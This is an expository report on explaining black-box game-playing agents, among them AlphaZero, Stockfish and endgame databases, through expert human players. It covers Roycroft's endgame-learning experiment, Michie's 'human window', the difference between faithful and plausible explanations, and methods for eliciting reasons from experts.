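# Using Expert Human Players to Explain Black-Box Game-Playing Agents

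## What it means to explain an agent through its expert players

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any human, and they have beaten professionals at StarCraft, a strategy video game. Most of these programs output a move without giving a reason for it. One way to get a reason is to have skilled players who have studied the program, or lost to it, try to explain what it is doing and why. In a well-known case, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with a more traditional design. DeepMind invited the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Woman International Master, to analyse the games, and the two then wrote a book, *Game Changer*. According to The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 article that draws on an interview with Sadler, the book classifies the patterns that they thought distinguished AlphaZero's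 chess from that of earlier programs.

The patterns came from two chess players and are expressed in chess players' language. Whether anything inside AlphaZero corresponds to these patterns is a separate, difficult question.

In this report, the *agent* is the program that someone wants to explain, and a *player* is always a human. A *black-box agent* is one whose moves a person can see but whose method of choosing them is hidden from that person. An *elicited explanation* is an account of the agent's behaviour that a researcher obtains by questioning a player.

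### How an agent chooses a move

Most strong chess agents combine two operations. *Search* looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on until it stops. *Evaluation* puts a number on each position where the search stops. The agent then works backwards from those numbers on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. If V(p) is the value of position p for the side whose turn it is, then

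V(p) = the largest value of −V(p′), over all positions p′ that one legal move can produce.

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the side that moved. Where the search stops, V(p) is the evaluation of p.

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, as a weighted sum of features:

E(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p).

Alan Turing's early chess program, IBM's Deep Blue and Stockfish up to version 11 all evaluated positions with a formula made up of separate features. One feature might count pawns, and another might measure the safety of the king or the freedom of the pieces. Anybody who knows chess can read such a formula term by term, but that doesn't explain why the program plays well. Sadler told The Gradient that much of the old Stockfish evaluation's initial assessment was wrong, and that the search corrected the errors by running through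 millions of positions. The program's strength came from this search, which was too large for anyone to follow, rather than from the formula.

AlphaZero replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts. The network takes in a position, estimates the likely result and gives each legal move a probability. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and these probabilities form a provisional one. Search then corrects it before the agent moves. AlphaZero learned its weights through *self-play*. It started with random moves, played against itself, and used each batch of games and their results to adjust the network, so that it better predicted those results and the moves search had preferred. Training used no human games from which the network could have picked up human reasons for choosing moves.

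Stockfish has since moved in the same direction, replacing nearly all of its hand-written evaluation with a small network. Leela, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, has a much larger network, and Sadler guesses that it plays at the level of a strong International Master without looking ahead at all. He thinks explanation has a chance here, because a person might learn to restate the network's judgement of a position but could not restate a search through millions of positions.

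### Endgame databases

An older sort of agent, the *endgame database* or tablebase, does no searching during play. It is a complete table of best moves for positions with only a few pieces on the board. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which the winning side can move to a marked position, then every position in which all the defender's moves lead to marked positions, and it repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The table also records the *depth* of each won position, which is the number of moves the win takes if both sides play perfectly.

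*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought such a table, for king and queen against king and rook, to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. The table covered about four million positions. The side with the queen can win nearly all of them, and chess masters could ordinarily count on doing so against any human opponent. Thompson's program played the side with the rook and always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest. Two International Masters, former world correspondence chess champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was a winning one.

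The program confused them by repeatedly separating the king and the rook. Chess players learn never to do this in such an ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind it, but the only answer available was "It's in the table."

This is an odd sort of black box, because Thompson hid nothing. Anyone could read an entry in the table, and he could describe the whole computation in a few sentences. The program chose each defensive move because, of the legal moves, it led to the position with the greatest depth. That reason is accurate, but it is the same for every move in every position, so it doesn't help a player with the next one. The table has four million particular facts and one general rule, but none of the intermediate ideas players think with, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Larger tables are worse in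 this respect. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* mentions endings with six pieces in which the attacker must find more than 200 accurate moves, and describes such play as "completely incomprehensible".

### Three different jobs for a player

People speak of players "explaining" an agent when the players may be doing any of three quite different things.

A player may watch the agent and interpret its play, which is mostly what Sadler does. He runs many games between chess engines from the same position, varies the conditions, and looks for what the successful games have in common. He might find, for example, that the games that succeed are those where the queens are exchanged. Both his evidence and his conclusion concern the agents' behaviour.

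A player may also learn to play like the agent and then explain their own moves. Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, has said that he sometimes asked himself during games what AlphaZero would do. If he then explained his choice, he would be describing his own thinking. Treating that as an explanation of AlphaZero assumes that similar moves have similar causes, but a player can learn to choose the same moves as an agent for different reasons.

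A second gap lies between the player and his own thinking. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Shapiro (1983) points out that a chemical company hires a spectroscopist to interpret spectra, not to explain how he does it. Shapiro argues that experts have largely forgotten how they learned their trade and typically cannot describe their own reasoning, though they are good at supplying instructive examples. If he is right, even a player who has fully absorbed an agent's style may be poor at explaining his own reasoning.

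In the remaining job, expert players explain their own moves and do not study the agent. Researchers record the players' reasons, and a program learns which reasons tend to go with which situations. When the agent acts in a similar situation, the program prints the reason a person would probably have given. This is a *rationale*, a reason in ordinary language that would make the action sensible whether or not it caused the action. A rationale may read well, but the players whose words it uses may never have seen the agent play.

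A player who interprets an agent by watching it can misread the evidence and be wrong about the agent. A player who has learned the agent's style may accurately explain their own play but not the agent's. An attached rationale can be right about the agent only by luck, unless someone tests it.

### Why the move is good, and why the agent chose it

"Why did it play that?" is ambiguous. A student usually wants to know what makes the move good, while an engineer worried about the agent's next move wants to know what produced this one. An agent's "reason" can only be shorthand for the features, numbers and past training that produced the move.

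The two answers can differ completely. The Independent's *Chess*, a newspaper column from the days of Deep Blue, gives a position in which White can capture a knight with a pawn. A good player sees that capturing would leave him with two light-squared bishops and two pawns on the edge of the board, and that no number of these pieces can force the black king out of its dark corner. He leaves the knight alone and wins slowly. The columnist supposes that a computer would rank the capture first because it raises the score from about +5 to nearly +8. "It wins a knight" would then correctly explain the program's choice, even though it is a bad reason to capture.

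Shapiro's work is the opposite case. The ending of king and pawn against king, with Black to move, has 83,622 legal positions, and he started with a database that classified each one as won or drawn. He then had a learning program build a decision rule from features a chess player would recognise, such as whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board before the enemy king catches it. The rule classifies every position correctly, and a player could use it to give a sound reason why a position is a win. But these reasons played no part in producing the database's classifications, which came from the backward computation, and that computation doesn't use such features.

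An explanation can therefore be good in two ways. It is *faithful* if it matches what actually produces the agent's behaviour, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. "It wins a knight" may be both. "This move has the greatest depth" is faithful to Thompson's program, but no player would find it satisfying. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is troublesome because people can't tell from the explanation alone that it is unfaithful, and chess masters are very good at producing plausible accounts of chess moves.

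Sadler tells a story that comes close to this. Peter Heine Nielsen, Carlsen's chief assistant, described how the team had found a new idea by reasoning that since AlphaZero liked one thing, it might like another. Sadler knew AlphaZero's games as well as anyone, and he had never seen it play the idea or anything on that theme. He told the story with admiration, as an example of people making a connection where none existed. The idea may have been excellent chess preparation, but as a claim about AlphaZero it rested on the judgment of a world champion's team and not, so far as Sadler knew, on any game.

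Expert approval therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether the explanation predicts the agent's moves in positions the player has not seen or, if they have the network itself, what probes detect in its internal activity. Even good prediction leaves some doubt. Shapiro's rule, for example, would predict all of the database's verdicts correctly.

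### Michie's human window

The British computer scientist Donald Michie worried about this problem before neural networks played good chess. By the usual standards, a learning program improves when its information becomes more accurate, becomes more plentiful or takes fewer resources to deliver. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added the aim of making the information intelligible to the user. He called the region in which programs meet this aim the *human window*.

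Michie started from the idea that many complete and correct programs can exist for the same task, differing in how they divide the work between calculation and memory. A program for queen against rook could contain only the rules of chess and search to the end of the game. At the other extreme is Thompson's table, which stores everything and calculates nothing. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino restate Michie's idea as two tests. A program is human-intelligible if a person can see why it works, and human-executable if a person could carry it out. The searching program passes the first test but fails the second, since a few layers of moves and replies exhaust anyone's short-term memory. The table passes only the second, because a person could print it like a telephone directory and play perfectly by looking up moves without knowing why they worked. The human window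 is the range between these extremes where a program passes both tests. Such a program might sort positions into recognisable types and attach a move to each type, or break the ending into stages, each with a modest goal and a short search.

Michie and Johnston describe the same window in terms of capacity. They estimate, to within about 50 per cent, that a person makes some 18 mental discriminations a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. A search tree may contain a million positions. At one discrimination per position, a person would need more than fifteen hours to check the tree behind a single move, so an agent could print out its entire search without explaining the move. Shapiro, who worked in Michie's circle, used a similar standard called "brain-compatible", which requires that a person be able to understand a representation and check it mentally against any example.

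Michie argued that opaque play matters even when it is correct, because people have to supervise machines, and a supervisor who cannot follow correct behaviour cannot recognise incorrect behaviour either. Berliner and Day, for example, would have taken the separation of king and rook for a blunder. If a similar program controlled air traffic, its supervisors would not know whether a strange instruction was brilliant or a fault. Michie and Johnston's industrial example is a Dutch steel mill whose output fell after it installed highly automated controls in 1975. The operators did not understand what the controlling computer was doing, learned to stand back, and then stepped in too late when something was wrong. The case is suggestive but not conclusive, because the new design also enclosed the path of the steel. The operators could no longer see the material they were rolling, and it is hard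 to say how much each problem contributed to the loss. Michie and Johnston also allow that opacity does no harm in many simpler tasks, where people are content so long as the results are good.

Their remedy was to build programs inside the window from the start and accept weaker performance. Van Emden and Vellino think this sacrifice might be unnecessary, because programs from the middle of the range need neither enormous memory nor enormous calculation and ought to be the cheapest to run. They admit that for small endings this holds only in an idealised market, since any real computer can now store the whole table. The builders of the leading chess agents did not accept Michie's trade-off. Stockfish's programmers replaced its readable evaluation with a stronger one that people cannot read.

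Asking players is the option left when nobody has built the agent to be understood, and it is not what Michie had in mind. He and Johnston were scathing about adding a friendly front end to an incomprehensible program. They compared it to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. A player's account has to leave a great deal out because it is small enough for a person to understand and the agent's computation is not. The account may still capture a real regularity in the agent's play. For some endings, though, there may be no account that a person could understand, and Michie thought that whether one exists had to be established task by task.

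### When to turn to players

The method makes most sense when researchers lack better alternatives. Inspecting the agent's internals would give them better evidence than a player's opinion if they could interpret what they found, but often they can't. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's network, and Thompson's table shows that having the network would not be enough to understand the agent. Researchers could at least start with the agent's own words if it produced any, but a chess agent produces moves, scores and expected continuations. Software can add explanations afterwards, as DecodeChess does for Stockfish, but Sadler said in 2022 that it delivers one very good insight along with about fifty irrelevant ones. A strong player is still needed to identify the good one.

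That points to the remaining condition, a community of skilled people who already study the agent for their own purposes. Top-level chess has such a community, because world championship contenders employ assistants known as seconds. Sadler thinks a second's main skill is translating the output of an engine far stronger than any human into something the player can use at the board. Researchers can draw on years of this work with little effort. But seconds do it to help their player win, and an idea can win games even if it misdescribes the engine.

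Skill at the game is not sufficient either; a player also needs time with the particular agent. Berliner and Day were masters, but when they first met Thompson's table they could not have explained its defence, and what they knew about the ending misled them. Sadler came to his later judgements after years with the games of AlphaZero and its successors. The endgame specialist John Roycroft also took the time in the 1980s, when he set out to learn an ending from a database.

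## Choosing players and letting them learn from the agent

Roycroft edited *EG*, an international magazine about chess endings, and had studied endings all his life, but he described himself as a strong player short of master standard. He was patient with one narrow kind of position and willing to write down everything he thought about it. A researcher who wants an explanation of an agent may need a player with those qualities more than one with a higher rating.

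### Whom to ask

Tournament professionals understand the game best, and many have worked with the strongest agents for years. But they may be poor informants, because an engine's idea is most useful while rivals don't know about it, which gives professionals a reason to keep it secret. They also have little need to work out why the engine rates a move highly once they know the move is good.

Analysts study positions without a tournament clock and usually write for readers. They range from amateurs like Roycroft to grandmasters like Sadler, so choosing an analyst doesn't have to mean accepting a weaker player. An analyst can spend months studying one agent, and other people can check what the analyst publishes.

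Commentators have the most practice at explaining play aloud. StarCraft has professional live commentators, known as *shoutcasters*, who explain matches as they happen. But they can rarely pause during a broadcast, so they are likely to give a stock reason for an agent's strange move before anyone has examined it. They may also have seen a given agent play only a few matches.

There are far more enthusiasts than top players, and where strong programs are free, they can spend as long with an agent as they like. But they are limited by what they can see in its play. The Gradient argues that more skilled users need better explanations. Software that flags blunders is enough for weak players, but top players' errors are mostly subtle and do their damage much later. An amateur may therefore accept an explanation that a grandmaster would question.

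An experiment suggests that players should not be chosen by rating alone, even though playing strength is easy to measure. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that they sent a single winning line from an endgame database to thirteen chess masters and endgame specialists, four of them grandmasters. The ending was king and queen against king and two bishops, and the win took 71 moves. In the covering letter, Roycroft asked the recipients to describe the major features of the play in their own words, and he enclosed his description of a different ending as a guide.

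Three of the thirteen replied, and all three asked to remain anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, though they may have had other reasons for not answering a request for hours of analysis. The replies differed. One player saw no phases in the win and thought the white king had little to do with it. Another divided the win into ten moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze the black pieces from both sides and 28 to push them into a corner. The third, who wrote the longest reply, thought the white king played a leading part because the queen could not win without its help, so White had to bring it to the centre.

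The player who wrote the longest reply doubted that the phases it described were real. The player wrote that people "invent" phases and short manoeuvres when they translate such play for other people, and asked, "but are they really there?" The player found no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres, suspected there was none, and asked for more examples.

All three probably needed more examples. Even a strong player who sees only one line of play cannot separate a plan from the accidents of that line. The player who gave the longest reply used some extra information from the computer about alternative moves, but none of the three had spent months with the database. Like Berliner and Day when they first encountered Thompson's table, they were skilled players who had spent little time with the agent.

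### Articulacy and expertise

Roycroft was more radical, concluding in *Expert Against Oracle*, the chapter describing his own experiment, that for research a specialist's articulacy matters more than expertise. He also thought one general test of articulacy could select good subjects in any field.

Roycroft starts from a puzzle in which the twelve flat shapes that can be made by joining five equal cubes must be packed into a three by four by five box. People begin by trying pieces at random. After several failures, they may notice that the same awkward shapes keep being left over, and decide to fit several of those together first and arrange the easier ones around them. "Several" and "awkward" are vague, and two people may apply them to different pieces. Roycroft argues that the strategy still helps, and that its vagueness even makes it easier to pass on. He suggests testing this by giving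 the strategy to one group of students and nothing to another, then comparing how quickly they solve the puzzle. If chess players also work from loose strategies that they notice and refine, the useful subjects are players who can describe their strategies.

A puzzle solver gets faster feedback than a chess player, though, because a piece that doesn't fit shows the mistake at once. In a long ending, a bad strategy may fail only after forty moves, and a player who cannot see why it failed may describe it very clearly and be wrong. Another objection is Shapiro's point that experts typically cannot describe their own reasoning. Michie and Hayes-Michie think that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the person who has it. If so, an articulate player may talk most fluently about the part of the skill that matters least. Experts are better at supplying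 examples than at describing their reasoning, so a researcher might look for players who can pick out a telling position as well as players who talk well.

Roycroft's case can't settle the matter, because he was both articulate and an expert, though not a master of the whole game. Before this project he had claimed mastery of a simpler ending, king and rook against king and knight. When Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a database in 1980, he played the winning side without an inaccurate move.

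His experience gives his claim some support. When he began on the new ending, he spent a long time trying to apply ideas that work elsewhere in chess, such as the importance of the centre and the mobility of the pieces. Most were of little or no use, and he had to replace or modify them. A stronger player might have had more such habits to unlearn.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A player needs enough skill to see why the natural alternatives to the agent's move fail. Beyond that level, the ability to explain clearly and time spent with the agent probably help more than extra playing strength. This is a judgement, because neither Roycroft's experiment nor the letters to the masters varied these qualities separately.

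### Roycroft's experiment

Roycroft chose the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the defender's knight stands diagonally next to a corner square with its king nearby. They stated, without analysis, that the bishops usually win but cannot once the defender reaches a position like this one. Later books repeated the verdict for more than 130 years. Roycroft questioned it in print in 1972, and at his suggestion Kenneth Thompson computed a database for the ending, which covers some 250 million positions. The results, published in 1983, showed that the bishops win from the supposedly safe position and from all others except a few elementary or bizarre ones. The longest wins take 66 moves.

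Roycroft picked the ending because he expected it to be too complex for an unaided specialist to master. In the first part of the experiment, he would study without the database, declare himself ready, and then play against it. In the second, he would study again with free use of the database, then take another test with the same number of positions.

He began in October 1984. His material included the published books in English, German and Russian, none of which covered the ending in useful depth. He also had twelve complete 66-move wins from Thompson's database, ten of them with lists of equally good alternative moves, the 32 deepest starting positions, and a table of the number of positions at each depth. An independent researcher had supplied three more complete wins. Those that ran to 67 moves later proved faulty, which shows that a player may be trying to find reasons for an error.

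Roycroft therefore had some help from the database during his private study. But the fifteen wins contained only about a thousand moves by White, and he couldn't ask about any others. He could see that the database played one bishop move, but couldn't find out what was wrong with another. In the second part, he could enter any legal position and see all the best moves and how many moves remained until the win, so he could test a mistaken idea and see exactly how many moves it added.

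He promised to keep a dated record of his thinking, including the positions he looked at, his sources, his discoveries and errors, and the times he returned to earlier material. The record ran to more than 200 pages. On 18 January 1985 he wrote that he was ready, the agreed signal that he could learn no more from private study.

The first test lasted from 29 March to 30 April 1985. Roycroft played the side with the bishops in ten winning positions, and the database defended perfectly. The experimenters timed his moves and did not let him take any back, but they let him analyse on a second board, as a correspondence player would. They also suspended the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. He won eight of the ten games and abandoned the other two, after 70 and 69 moves.

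In the second test, after working with the database, he won seven, abandoned two and spoiled one with an error.

### How he described the ending

Roycroft had already divided the longest wins into five phases in 1983, when he and Thompson published the database's results in *EG*, and his chapter on the experiment updates that division. In the first phase, Black's pieces restrain White's king or one of the bishops, and White needs between six and twelve moves to free it. White then drives Black slowly out of the centre, and by about move 20 Black has taken refuge in the Kling and Horwitz position. In the third phase, which takes six or seven moves, White aims for one of very few positions, probably only four, from which Black has to leave the refuge. For about the next 23 moves, Black keeps trying to set up the refuge again in one corner or another. In the last dozen moves, Black loses the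 knight.

This is the kind of intermediate idea that Thompson's table lacks. It breaks a 66-move win into a series of goals, one of which is a position that a player can recognise. It also reverses the advice in older books, which was for the defender to head for the Kling and Horwitz position because it was thought safe. Roycroft expected future books to advise the attacker to steer towards it, because the way to win from there would be known.

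The description is much weaker for the fourth phase, which takes up about a third of the win. Roycroft called the play there complex and fluid, marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". This describes how the moves look, but it doesn't help anyone find them.

He did have one new concept for this phase, *knight's distance*, which is the number of moves the black knight needs to get back to its post in the refuge. If the post is b7, a knight on a5, c5, d6 or d8 is at distance one. Roycroft divided the squares at distance two into those where the knight often stands and those where it seldom does because White controls the centre. He used this number to estimate how far the win had progressed and to help decide which plans to consider. He said it let him judge with confidence but not certainty.

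Knight's distance is a rough substitute for depth that anybody can work out by counting knight moves. The database records depth exactly, but no player can calculate it at the board. Like the features in Shapiro's rule, knight's distance was not used to build the database, but it could still describe a real regularity. A researcher could test this by sorting positions by knight's distance and checking whether the wins get longer as the distance shrinks.

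### What the scores mean

Roycroft's wins show how often he succeeded but not how well he played. For that he used a ratio. If D₁ to D₁₀ are the depths of the ten starting positions and m₁ to m₁₀ are the numbers of moves he made from them, then

efficiency = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₀) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀).

A perfect player would score 100 per cent. Roycroft scored 38 per cent in the first test and 51.4 per cent in the second, so he went from about 2.6 moves to just under two for every move needed.

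He pointed out a flaw in this measure. An abandoned game adds its full depth to the numerator but only the moves he played to the denominator, so giving up immediately would improve the score. For example, if one of the games he gave up after 70 moves had started at depth 50, it would count as 50/70, or 71 per cent, far above his average.

Michie reviewed the same experiment using a refinement called *path efficiency*, which treats an abandoned game as taking infinitely many moves. The simplest way to apply it is to calculate D/m for each position separately, score each abandoned game as zero, and take the average. A player who won eight games at 40 per cent each and abandoned two would score 32 per cent.

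Both measures treat all wasted moves alike. A player who shuffles a bishop back and forth for ten moves loses as much as one who lets Black back into the refuge and needs ten moves to recover. Roycroft instead proposed penalties based on his phases, with a small penalty for a slow move within a phase, a larger one for a move that set the win back by a phase, and the largest for throwing the win away. The experimenters did not adopt the scheme, partly because the division into phases was still subjective, an objection that applies equally to using the phases as an explanation.

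Roycroft's efficiency rose from 38 to 51.4 per cent, as one would expect if access to the database had helped him, but other causes could also have produced the rise. The second test used different positions, and ten positions are few enough that a lucky selection could matter. He had also had more time, and the first test had given him ten long games of practice against perfect defence. If failed games counted towards the second total as they had towards the first, the figure also depends on when he gave up. Separating these effects would have required a second player who studied for the same amount of time without the database, but Roycroft was the only player. The fall from eight wins to seven is even weaker evidence, because a player with a steady three-in-four chance of winning would often score eight in one set of ten and seven in another.

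The experimenters withheld many of the first test's statistics from Roycroft until he had taken the second test, in case the figures helped him, so his account of the first test leaves them out.

Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had not mastered the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Matej Guid and colleagues, who later worked on rules for teaching the mate with bishop and knight, called the outcome a "limited success". Both descriptions fit the results. Winning seven or eight games out of ten against perfect defence is impressive in an ending that writers had misjudged for more than a century. But after months of full-time access to every answer, a specialist could still fail in three winning positions out of ten.

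The tests also measured Roycroft's play but did not test his account of the ending. He may have won some games through calculation and memory, with little help from the five phases. A better test would have followed his own proposal for the packing puzzle, giving the phases to one group of players and nothing to another, then comparing how often each group won.

### From databases to books

The grandmaster John Nunn used the same kind of database to write three books for other players, published between 1992 and 1995, on rook endings, pawnless endings, and endings with bishops and knights. In *Chess endgame news*, Haworth (2019) reissued a 1998 article in which he and M. Velliste call the trilogy remarkable and ground-breaking and credit it with analysing more than twenty of Thompson's endings. Nunn ended the last book confident that writers would go on to explain endgames "in more human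 friendly terms".

According to Nunn (1993), a player can use such a database to check and correct published theory, analyse a finished game, or explore an ending interactively. A player can also look for general rules that hold widely but not always, and reduce some simple positions to a form that a person could memorise.

In the interactive work, Nunn gives a key role to *mutual zugzwang*, a position in which each side would do better if the other had to move. The longest reply about queen against two bishops, written by an anonymous master, shows why these positions are useful. The computer had found only one mutual zugzwang in that ending, a draw with White to move but a win for White with Black to move. If all the pieces stand one file further to the left, White wins whoever is to move. The master inferred from this that Black has essentially one drawing set-up, known since the eighteenth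 century, along with perhaps a few positions that lead to it.

A database can show which moves win, but it doesn't contain the reasons, so a player has to supply them. Haworth and Velliste give an example from the endgame of king and pawn against king. White, to move, has a king on d1 and a pawn on c3, and Black has a king on f8. Moving the king to c2 wins, while moving it to d2 only draws. They explain that moving to c2 gains the *opposition*, an advantage that comes from making the other king give way when the two face each other. A player can then test this idea by looking up other positions where it should apply and checking how often it gives the right move.

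General rules tend to have exceptions, even in an ending this small. Haworth and Velliste note that programmers kept adding rules for it and kept finding positions the rules didn't handle, and that a player of master strength missed a win when tested. Nunn writes of rules of wide though not universal application, so a reader who learns the rule also needs to know roughly where it stops applying.

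Players can still learn something useful from written analysis. *A Database as a Second* describes a game between grandmasters Jan Timman and Jon Speelman at Linares in 1992. They adjourned it in a position that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won.

Timman's win can't show how much the published analysis helped him, because strong players could sometimes win the ending without a database. In *Brace of bishops*, a column in The Spectator, Keene recalls winning it at Alicante in 1975, in a game that lasted 17 hours in all. Timman's opponent was also human and would not have found the longest resistance at every move, whereas Roycroft's did. The win does show that a grandmaster thought the analysis worth studying and succeeded after using it.

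### Experiments with engines

No one has a complete table for a full chess position, so a player who studies Stockfish or Leela has no recorded depth to check an idea against. Sadler makes up for this with a large number of engine games. He told The Gradient that engines can bring out the key points of a position but never the one that really matters, which he tries to find in the games himself.

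Suppose he collects a hundred games from one position. White wins 60 of the 70 in which queens are exchanged and 10 of the 30 in which they stay on. The exchange might be a result of White's advantage rather than its cause, because a side that is already winning often finds it easier to force one. He therefore can't conclude from these games alone that White should exchange queens.

Sadler's method has an advantage over reading finished games here, because the person running the engines chooses where the games start. A player could start one batch just after a queen exchange and another just after White has avoided it, with the same engines and thinking time. If White still does better in the first batch, the advice to exchange queens is much more reliable. Using several engines also helps, because a single program repeats its misjudgments across a hundred games.

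By then, the player has learned mainly about the position. White may be right to exchange queens, and the engine may reliably do so, even if nothing in the engine corresponds to the rule "exchange queens when attacking on this side". The games alone can't show which of the engine's numbers led to the exchange.

Players can also test whether Leela's move depends on search by having it choose from the network alone, without looking ahead, and then letting it search. If the move stays the same, the network had already chosen it without search. If the move changes, the player can follow the main continuation to look for what in the search caused the change. The test doesn't explain why the network chooses a move.

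For *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan worked from games that AlphaZero had already played. These games are good evidence of what AlphaZero does, but the book's comparison with earlier engines is harder to establish. AlphaZero was winning many of the games, and a stronger program may reach attractive positions more often just because it is stronger. A fair comparison would give AlphaZero and an earlier engine the same positions and count how often each chose the move that fits the pattern.

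Outside players can run that comparison on Leela but not on AlphaZero. Leela's weights are different, so a pattern that appears in both is probably not an accident of one training run. A pattern missing from Leela may still exist in AlphaZero. DeepMind, which had access, later taught grandmasters from selected AlphaZero positions.

A player's purpose also affects what the player notices. Sadler distinguishes between solving a chess problem and solving a human problem, in which the opponent has limited memory and calculating ability. A second, who helps a player prepare for games, works on the human problem. A second's account of an engine therefore tends to leave out features of its play that no person could use, even if they contribute a lot to its strength.

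### Forming a plan first

Go players can now have a strong program evaluate every move in their games. The program shows the move it rates highest, the sequence it predicts will follow, and an estimate of the score or the chance of winning, but it doesn't explain its choices. Memorising the recommended moves is impractical because there are far too many of them and each depends on the stones around it.

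A more useful routine is to form a hypothesis before looking at the program's output. After a loss, the player first decides what went wrong, perhaps their judgement of the position, their plan, or one move that looked natural at the time. They also note any alternative they considered and what they think it would have achieved. They then turn on the program and test their plan as a scientist would test a hypothesis, using the program's replies to try to refute it.

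Suppose a player loses a group of stones and believes that one defensive move would have saved the game. She writes down the move and the continuation she expects, then enters the move into the program. If the estimated score hardly changes, losing the group probably did not decide the game. If the score improves sharply but the program continues in a way she did not foresee, the move may work for a different reason than she thought.

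Writing the hypothesis down first makes it a prediction that can fail, which matters because a good player can find a reason for almost any move after seeing it. It also gives researchers a dated record of what the player believed before seeing the agent's answer, much as Roycroft's notes did.

A refutation can still be hard to interpret. A sound plan may fail because the player chose the wrong moment for it, and the player can't tell from the program's reply whether the plan or the timing was at fault. If the plan works against every reply, the player has learned that it is good, but the program may have chosen the same move for its effect on the other side of the board. A player can also test only ideas they already have. When the program's play depends on something Go players have no concept for, the player will see one prediction after another fail without learning what to predict instead.

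## Questioning the player

When Michie and Hayes-Michie asked chess masters to describe a long win in their own words, the three who replied disagreed about whether the white king mattered. The open question may partly explain this. When each player chooses what to talk about, one describes phases and another describes what a single piece does, so the researcher can't tell how much they disagree. To get comparable answers, the researcher has to decide when to ask, what to ask, and how much the player should know beforehand.

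### Ways of asking

The simplest procedure is to have players say what they are thinking while they play against the agent or watch a replay of it. The record is called a *think-aloud protocol*. The researcher should do little more than remind players to keep talking, because asking for reasons changes the task. Even "tell me whenever it does something strange" makes them keep checking for strangeness, which they might not otherwise do. Thinking aloud needs almost no preparation, but someone has to transcribe and sort hours of talk, much of it useless. Players also tend to fall silent when they are busiest. In StarCraft, this is likely to be mid-battle, when the researcher most wants to hear from them. Pausing a replay gives them time to talk, but they are then watching the game rather than playing it.

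The researcher can instead let the player finish the game undisturbed, then play back a recording and ask what they were thinking at each point. This takes at least as long as the game itself. By then the player knows how the game ended and has forgotten some of their thoughts, and they may fill the gaps with what they see on the screen. A player who says "I expected it to attack on the left" may be remembering that thought, or may have inferred it from watching themselves defend on the left.

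The *critical decision method* takes much longer and covers much less material. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. The interviewer and the expert go over one hard decision several times. On the first pass, the expert tells the story without interruption. On the second, they build a timeline together and settle what the expert knew at each moment. On the third, the interviewer asks, for each turning point, what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen, and which other options they considered. On the last, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have done or what the expert would have done if one fact had been different.

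With an agent, the hard decision might be a move that the player took a long time to understand. The method needs a skilled interviewer and can take a couple of hours for a single decision, so it covers very little of the agent's play. Players are likely to choose memorable moves, which may not be typical. They can also tidy their account each time they retell it, so by the fourth pass it may be more coherent than their thinking was.

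Asking a fixed sequence of questions, in the same words and at set points in a game, lets a researcher compare answers across players and positions. Most of the work is in preparing the questions. The sequence gets tedious, and players give an answer at every stop, even if they hadn't thought about that move before the researcher asked.

### Can people report their own reasons?

All these procedures assume that people can say something accurate about their own thinking. Psychologists have argued about this for decades.

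*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a cause, they use general beliefs about what makes people act to pick one that seems plausible. They are right when the real cause is noticeable and is one that people expect to have that effect. Otherwise, they give a wrong answer just as fluently.

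Much of their evidence came from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, volunteers took a series of electric shocks during a learning task and then had to repeat it. Some got a good reason for the second series, and others were told little more than that the experimenter was curious. The second group learned better the next time and had weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had defended. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, before the essay, they gave their new opinion.

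Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that such failures came from asking for the wrong thing. In their model, a person can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud may require putting an image into words, but that does not change the course of the thinking. A person asked about something they never attended to has to infer an answer, which can be wrong.

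On this account, the timing and form of a question matter a great deal. A report during the task is best, followed by a report just after it about one particular episode. The worst is an answer to a general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because the person has forgotten most of the episodes and generalizes from the unrepresentative few they remember. Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between claiming to have had a thought and producing it. A yes to the question of whether someone used subgoals is hardly evidence, since people can say yes without consulting any memory. If they name a specific subgoal that fits the problem and their other behaviour, it is much harder to explain how they could have done so without having had it.

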